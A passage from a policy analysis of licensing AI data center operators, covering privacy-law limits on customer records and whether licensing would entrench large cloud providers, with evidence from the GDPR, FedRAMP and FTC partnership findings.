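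The Constitution's limits on searches protect customers less. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that people have no constitutional right to privacy in the records their banks keep about them. By that reasoning, a developer would have little claim to privacy in its cloud bills. The Court made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), requiring a warrant for long-term records of a phone's location because they reveal so much about a person's life. A developer could argue that second-by-second readings from its chips reveal its research, but a court would probably consider them less private than a person's movements.

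A law that let inspectors demand customer records from data centers would probably have to give operators a chance to contest a demand before complying. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because it gave hotels no such chance. The Court allows broader inspections in a few closely regulated industries, such as gun sales, but it refused to treat hotels as one of them even though they needed licenses. Licensing data center operators might therefore not be enough to permit broader inspections.

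The Consumer Choice Center (2024), an advocacy group, objected that identity records stored under the cloud rule would be a "high-value target for malicious actors" and that police could already get the information they needed with warrants. The risk of theft is much smaller if providers keep detailed records on only a few large companies. Police need grounds for suspicion before they can seek a warrant, so they couldn't use warrants to discover training runs they didn't know about.

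### European data law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts both the collection and the disclosure of personal data, which covers information about people but not companies. It would apply to the birth dates and home addresses that Egan and Heim want providers to collect from owners and key staff, but generally not to records of a company's chip-hours.

Under the GDPR, a provider must have a legal basis for collecting personal data. A duty under EU or national law qualifies, but one under American law does not, so an American provider would need another basis, such as a legitimate interest in complying with US rules, and could collect only what was necessary. Under the GDPR, a foreign government's order is also not sufficient reason to send personal data abroad. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to guard against foreign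 government access to non-personal data held in the EU, which could include records of chip use, if that access would conflict with European law.

Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a valid US order can require an American provider to hand over data it stores abroad, so a provider with a cluster in Germany could face conflicting American and European demands. A European law requiring the same reports as American law would remove much of the conflict, which is another reason for allied countries to adopt matching rules.

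### How far metadata is enough

Metadata is information about a customer's use of the chips, such as billing records, rather than the code or data on them. An operator can use it to identify large customers and report that a large training run may be under way, but not to judge whether the run is dangerous. An operator relying on metadata could therefore enforce an official's refusal to allow a run but couldn't responsibly make that decision itself.

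Egan and Heim expect a strong backlash from the industry if the rules intrude much further on customers' privacy, and they point to the FBI's 2016 dispute with Apple.

Metadata can still be commercially sensitive. If SpaceXAI monitored Anthropic's chips closely enough to recognize training, it could learn when its competitor was preparing a new model. A law requiring such monitoring should therefore keep the results away from the operator's own AI developers.

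### Whether the burden is fair

Operators earn large sums from training runs and are often the first outside companies to learn of them, so it seems reasonable to make them do some of the checking. In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed more generally that liability should fall on whoever can avoid a harm most cheaply. Operators are clearly in the best position to identify customers and measure their chip use at low cost, because a regulator would have to spend much more to gather the same information from outside.

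The argument fails when the harm depends on what the model can do, which the developer can test and the operator normally can't. An operator that had to pay for harm caused by a model it couldn't inspect would in effect be insuring the developer. The operator's profits are a good reason to make it pay for careful checks, but not for harm those checks would have missed.

Operators may not bear the cost of the checks for long. Chips were scarce in 2026, so operators could probably pass much of that cost on to developers through higher prices.

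In return for their duties, banks also get a charter that lets them accept federally insured deposits. Operators receive no comparable benefit. The government could offer faster permits, which Smith requested from the Senate in 2025, to sites whose operators accept the checks.

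## Whether licensing would entrench the largest cloud companies

Critics expect licensing to benefit the operators that hold licenses by keeping competitors out of the market. Some costs of a license, such as audits and compliance staff, would be nearly the same for operators of any size, so they would burden small operators more. The largest companies would help write the license conditions because officials would need their technical advice. A newcomer would need a license before it could earn anything from a large cluster, while the established companies would probably be among the first to get licenses.

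### How a license could raise competitors' costs

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a license costs any operator $20 million a year. One operator has yearly revenue of $100 billion and another has $500 million:

$20 million ÷ $100 billion = 0.02 percent

$20 million ÷ $500 million = 4 percent

If both operators have a 10 percent profit margin, the license costs the large one 0.2 percent of its profit and the small one 40 percent.

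In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained why a company might welcome a cost imposed on both itself and its competitors. The company gains if the cost hurts its competitors enough to raise the market price by more than the company's own cost per unit rises. Because competitors with higher costs sell less, the company doesn't have to drive them out of business or sell at a loss first, as it would in a price war. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which may cost the dominant company nothing.

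In the illustration, the large operator would recover its $20 million if prices rose by 0.02 percent. If they rose by 0.1 percent and it sold as much as before, it would take in an extra $100 million. But a fixed yearly fee doesn't raise the cost of supplying another chip-hour, so a small operator that stays in business would have little reason to raise prices. The harm would come from operators closing, selling themselves to a larger company or never entering the market.

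Badly written standards could cost small operators more than licensing fees would. Microsoft's blueprint left "safety architecture" undefined. If a regulator defined it as whatever Microsoft's data centers already do, Microsoft would pay nothing to comply, while a competitor might have to rebuild its systems. Tech Policy Press reports that some smaller cloud providers in Britain have complained that the largest ones have unfair access to politicians and senior civil servants. The smaller providers compete with the companies they are complaining about, so their complaints are weak evidence of actual influence.

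The large companies haven't consistently acted as if regulation would help them. Amazon and Microsoft both objected to the 2024 cloud rule, and Smith spoke against pre-approval of AI models in 2025. But a license could still shut out small operators even if nobody intended it to.

### Cloud market shares in 2026

Companies worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55 percent more than a year earlier, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported by Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*. These were the largest providers:

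| Provider | Share, Q3 2025 | Share, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 29% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% |
| Google | 13% | 16% |
| Oracle | 3% | 4% |
| Alibaba | 4% | 4% |
| SpaceXAI | Not in the top ten | 3% |
| Anthropic | Not in the top ten | 2% |
| CoreWeave | Not given | 2% |

Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put the combined cloud market share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at 61 percent in the third quarter of 2023, 62 percent a year later and 63 percent in 2025. Their combined share has hardly changed over that time, although Google has gained on Amazon.

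These figures include ordinary cloud services such as data storage. Ownership of AI chips has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five companies held 71 percent of the world's AI compute by the end of 2025. But one of them, Meta, uses most of its chips itself.

Specialist AI clouds are growing quickly from a small base. In *Neoclouds Currently Growing by Over 200% per Year*, Synergy Research Group forecast that they would earn more than $23 billion in 2025 and almost $180 billion in 2030. But Gartner, another research firm, predicts that they will have 20 percent of a $267 billion market for AI cloud services in 2030, or about $53 billion, according to ServerNews' *Gartner* (2026). The two firms probably define the market differently, but the gap shows how uncertain such forecasts are.

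Specialist clouds and AI developers bought $47.5 billion of Nvidia's data-center products in the quarter it reported in November 2026, or 44 percent of the total, according to the investor Tunguz (2026) in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*. Their share was 45 percent the quarter before and fell as Nvidia tightened its financing terms. The hyperscalers bought the rest. They are also building their own chips, so Nvidia's figures understate their share of new compute.

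Many specialist clouds may not stay independent even without a license requirement. According to Gibson's *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure* (2026), they have large orders, including 2026 commitments from Anthropic of about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda, but are spending far more cash than they bring in. *需要は強いのに売られるネオクラウド 80％超が独立維持は困難との予測も* (クラウド Watch, 2026) reported a forecast that more than 80 percent would struggle to stay independent, and described their expansion as dependent on debt. A new cost could therefore harm them more than its size suggests, and it would be hard to tell which failures a license had caused.

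The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025) found high barriers to entry in the cloud market even without licensing. It estimated that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 percent of the market for rented computing infrastructure in the UK and the European Economic Area in 2024, while Google had 5 to 10 percent. A newcomer has to spend heavily on data centers and equipment and can't recover most of the money if it fails. Larger providers also have lower average costs. Fewer than 1 percent of customers switch providers each year, partly because providers charge them to move their data.

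Some of these findings apply less to frontier training. The CMA noted that only a small number of customers, mainly AI developers, rent AI chips as raw infrastructure. These customers can negotiate, and OpenAI and Anthropic already use several suppliers, while a start-up with all its data on one cloud has less bargaining power.

### What happened to website suppliers after the GDPR

The GDPR, a European privacy law, provides some of the best evidence on whether compliance rules help large suppliers. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) studied the outside companies that websites use to sell advertising, count visitors and host videos. These companies often receive visitors' personal data, so using them is a legal risk for the website. Regulators began enforcing the GDPR on May 25, 2018, with possible fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue.

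The researchers followed more than 27,000 popular websites through 2018. They visited each site repeatedly with software that made them look like a user in France and recorded which outside companies the site contacted. One week after enforcement began, the websites were using 15 percent fewer suppliers. They were more likely to keep the largest ones, especially Google and Facebook. Concentration rose by 17 percent in the supplier market as a whole and by 25.3 percent in advertising.

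By the end of 2018, both the number of suppliers per website and overall concentration had returned to their earlier levels. But advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely, was still 6.3 percent more concentrated. *Privacy and Market Concentration*, the version of the study published in 2023, reports the same overall pattern.

The short-term result is more reliable, because three-quarters of the drop in supplier use came within two days of the deadline. The later recovery is harder to interpret, because the use of outside suppliers had been growing for years and regulators didn't fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020. Websites may have gone back to small suppliers because they saw little risk of punishment, in which case a strictly enforced law might have had a more lasting effect.

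Compute customers might also favor large suppliers. A developer planning a three-month training run wouldn't want its data center operator to lose its license halfway through, so it might choose Microsoft over a start-up even if both were licensed. But a website can drop a supplier in an afternoon, whereas a developer signs contracts for years and can investigate an operator first. A license could even help small operators by giving customers official evidence that these operators met the standard. The study gives good reason to expect customers to favor large suppliers when the law is uncertain, but its percentages can't be used to predict the effect on the compute market.

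### Cloud certification for US government agencies

The US government already runs a program, FedRAMP, that resembles an operator license. Federal agencies are supposed to use only cloud services that have a FedRAMP security authorization. Providers have long criticized the program as slow and expensive, according to FedScoop's *Agency FedRAMP usage increased but challenges persist, watchdog finds*. FSCAC, the program's federal advisory committee, wrote in a draft memo that small businesses face "significant barriers to entry" because of complex and costly requirements.

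The evidence on the cost of FedRAMP authorization is poor. According to ExecutiveGov's *Matt Goodrich Unveils FedRAMP Authorization Baseline Cost Analysis*, the program's director once put the median cost for a mid-range provider at $2.25 million, plus $1 million a year for monitoring. That estimate came from only four providers, all of which had gone through an older version of the process. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) could not establish what authorizations actually cost. The estimates it found ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions, and agencies and providers calculated them in different ways.

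On the director's figures, an operator with $500 million in revenue would pay 0.45 percent of one year's revenue for authorization and 0.2 percent a year after that. Both are much less than the 4 percent in the illustration above, but the same cost could still deter a company with $5 million in revenue.

Small companies still take part in FedRAMP. FedRAMP (2018) reported that more than 30 percent of its cloud providers were small businesses, and GAO found that authorizations grew by 60 percent between 2019 and 2023. These figures count companies and authorizations, not sales, so large providers could still have most of the business. They also leave out companies that gave up or never applied.

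FedRAMP is closer to an operator license than the GDPR is, because the government approves cloud services before agencies use them. But a provider that fails can still sell to customers outside the federal government, and nine agencies told GAO they were using services without authorization. An operator refused a license for a large cluster would have no such alternative for its largest jobs. The government has been reforming FedRAMP, which celebrated the first full "Class C" certification under its new "20x" process in November 2026. It is too early to know whether the new process helps small providers.

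### Operators that invest in AI developers

Licensing could also affect competition between AI developers, because the largest cloud companies own parts of some developers and compete with others. Staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer-protection agency, described these ties in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (January 2025), using internal documents that the FTC had ordered five companies to provide. By then, according to public sources the staff cited, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic.

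The partnerships generally give the cloud company an ownership stake in the developer and a share of its revenue, and require the developer to spend much of the investment on that company's cloud. At least one of the cloud companies regularly received sensitive financial and business information. One document warned that cloud partners might start "cloning" developers' research.

The FTC staff also raised the possibility that a cloud company might limit other developers' access to chips to help its partner, but they didn't report finding that any had. One company did complain internally that "scarce GPU resources are being disproportionately used by a few large customers", who received steep discounts, and a 2023 document described a growing number of start-ups that a provider couldn't serve.

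A license that requires cloud companies to refuse unlawful training runs could make this conflict of interest worse. Suppose a start-up that competes with Google's AI models asks to rent 50,000 of Google's chips. To check that the run is lawful, Google might ask about its size, dates and purpose, and so learn when to expect a competing model. Google could then delay the contract by saying it doubted the start-up's compliance. The start-up would have trouble proving that the real motive was commercial, because the law would require Google to be careful.

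Google would learn some of this anyway from an order for 50,000 chips. A license would mainly add questions about the customer's purpose and give Google a respectable reason to refuse the order. If the regulator gave developers approval codes, as suggested earlier, Google would have little reason to ask those questions and could not easily use the license as an excuse to turn a customer away.

The study shows a plausible danger but does not prove abuse. The staff wrote that they had not assessed whether anyone had broken the law, and that judging the effect on competition would require evidence from other companies in the market. The law firm Troutman wrote in *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) that the significance of the findings was uncertain under the Trump administration. The terms of the partnerships may also have changed since the staff collected their documents in 2024. OpenAI,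 for example, no longer relies on Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider.

### An export rule that favors American operators

BIS's November 2026 rule gives American operators an advantage by design, because exporters that file reports can ship chips to them in Thailand, Malaysia and three other countries without the new license. A Thai technology industry source quoted in The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) expects Amazon, Microsoft and Google to face the least disruption. Thai operators could wait longer for chips and pay more to check their customers, and projects under construction might be late. According to the newspaper, analysts believe some corporate customers may move to the American clouds to be sure of getting the latest chips. The newspaper didn't name the people making these predictions, and it published them the day the rule took effect.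 There are no figures yet on whether customers are moving.

The exclusion depends on nationality rather than size, so CoreWeave qualifies while a much larger operator based in Singapore would not. BIS has a security reason for the difference, since it can punish an American company more easily if chips go missing. But the effect on Thai operators is the same, and reducing paperwork would not remove it. A licensing law could create a similar advantage if, for instance, it automatically approved every operator that already had a large cluster.

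### How far better rules could protect small operators

The simplest way to protect smaller providers is to set a high threshold. At the rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour assumed earlier, one chip in constant use brings in $21,900 a year, so an operator with $500 million in revenue would have about 23,000 H100s. The federal reporting rule proposed in 2024 had a threshold of about 100,000 H100s, counting 16-bit operations. If licensing used the same threshold, this operator wouldn't need a license. An operator just above the threshold would earn about $2.2 billion a year, and a $20 million license would cost 0.9 percent of that revenue.

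| Cluster that needs a license | Yearly revenue at $2.50 per chip-hour | Share taken by a $20 million cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | $2.19 billion | 0.9% |
| 20,000 H100s | $438 million | 4.6% |
| 750 H100s | $16.4 million | 122% |

But a cluster of 20,000 H100s can perform 10^26 FLOP in about 145 days, so a regulator worried about slower training runs would want a lower threshold. That would require licenses from operators for which the license is a serious expense. The last row uses the threshold in BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access. The rule applies only to service for certain foreign customers, but a general license at that threshold would cost more than the cluster earns. A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring less from operators of smaller clusters, perhaps only registration and identity checks.

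Supporters of licensing can also argue that any operator able to meet the conditions would get a license. Microsoft made a similar point when it promised developers a choice of several vendors. Whether this is enough depends a great deal on how long the government takes to decide. An operator with 100,000 idle H100s would lose $6 million in rent a day, or $540 million over a 90-day wait, which is 27 times the yearly cost in the illustration.

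Amazon could keep earning from its other sites while it waited for a license, whereas a newcomer might have no revenue and a large debt to repay. To avoid this, the government could let operators apply before they start building and promise a decision by the time the site is ready. Construction often takes more than a year, so the regulator would have enough time. The regulator could also grant a provisional license if it missed the deadline.

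Another reply is that few companies can build frontier clusters anyway. A large site costs tens of billions of dollars, so a company would rarely decide against building one over $20 million a year. This is convincing for the largest sites, but newcomers can still enter the market. SpaceXAI owns the chips at the world's largest site and entered Synergy's top ten only in 2026. CoreWeave's 2 percent share implies revenue of roughly $13 billion a year, so $20 million would be a minor expense for it. A slow or expensive license could do more harm to smaller companies that might grow to CoreWeave's size.

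None of these measures would stop an operator from favoring its own AI developers. A license could bar operators from refusing lawful customers, or offering them worse terms, because they are competitors. The original version of California's SB 1047 moved in this direction by requiring operators to publish their prices. A strict equal-price rule would prevent ordinary discounts for large orders, so the law would probably have to allow price differences that reflect differences in cost.

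### Regulating clouds as utilities or separating them from AI

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that high costs and economies of scale tend to leave only a few companies in control of important parts of the AI industry, including cloud computing. They would draw on the laws governments have used to regulate railroads, banks and telephone networks.

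Under utility-style regulation, a cloud company would have to serve every lawful customer on fair and equal terms, and a regulator might also control its prices. This duty is compatible with a duty to refuse unapproved training runs if only the government can disapprove a run. The company would then have to accept everyone except customers on an official list, which would leave it less freedom to discriminate than it has now.

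Structural separation would prohibit a company from both running a large cloud and developing AI models. Congress set a precedent in 1906, when it barred railroads from carrying most goods they produced themselves, because a railroad that also owned coal mines could charge competing mines more or delay their shipments. A similar law for AI might make Google choose between renting out its chips and developing its own models. Amazon and Microsoft might have to sell their stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI.

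Separation would also help enforce an operator license. A developer that owns its cluster has no outside operator to check it or cut it off. If the law also stopped developers from owning very large clusters, companies such as Meta and SpaceXAI would have to rent them. Such a law would intervene much more than anything in Microsoft's blueprint.

Separating cloud companies from AI developers could be very disruptive. Google designs its chips and models together, which probably makes both better. Cloud companies have paid for much of the growth of OpenAI and Anthropic, and FTC staff found that they give their partners discounted compute. Without those investments, developers might have less money and fewer chips, at least for a time. Equal-treatment rules are less disruptive, but a regulator has to detect violations, while separation removes much of cloud companies' incentive to favor their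 own or their partners' models.

Britain's experience suggests that governments may hesitate to use even the milder approach. In July 2025, the CMA's inquiry group recommended investigations that could have led to binding rules of conduct for Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. In March 2026, the CMA's board decided not to prioritize those investigations, according to the law firm Macfarlanes. Instead, it accepted non-binding commitments from the two companies on data-transfer fees and on making their services work with other clouds, Tech Policy Press reported. An October update in the CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026) said more could be done to improve customers' choice.

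Customer checks and competition policy can also go together. According to a reply in *Issues in Science and Technology*, policy researcher Asad Ramzanali's *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* argues for more competition between clouds and also proposes a duty to identify customers. Checking the identity of the largest customers would require much less of a small operator than getting a full license.

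### Evidence that would settle the question

Governments could collect much of the missing evidence at little cost. ITIF (2020) recommended that Congress make FedRAMP track how long providers of different sizes take to get authorization. A licensing agency could publish the same figures from the start, along with the number of withdrawn applications. If small operators waited twice as long as large ones for similar sites, that would be strong evidence that licensing entrenches large companies, even if the fees were low.

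Researchers could also look at the size of new clusters. A license that costs operators little shouldn't affect how large they build their clusters. If many operators stopped just below the licensing threshold, that would be good evidence that the license was holding back their growth.

Researchers could also track which operators developers use before and after a law takes effect, as Johnson and colleagues did with websites. They could continue for several years, since most of the GDPR's effect on concentration disappeared within months. They would need a comparison with countries that had no such law, because many specialist clouds may close or merge anyway.

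The November 2026 export rule is an early chance to try this. If operators in Thailand and Malaysia lose customers to American clouds faster than similar operators in countries outside the license requirement, the exclusion is probably part of the reason. The comparison would be imperfect because the rule also restricts service to Chinese customers, on whom some of these operators depend. Researchers could partly correct for that by separately examining operators that had few Chinese customers before the rule.
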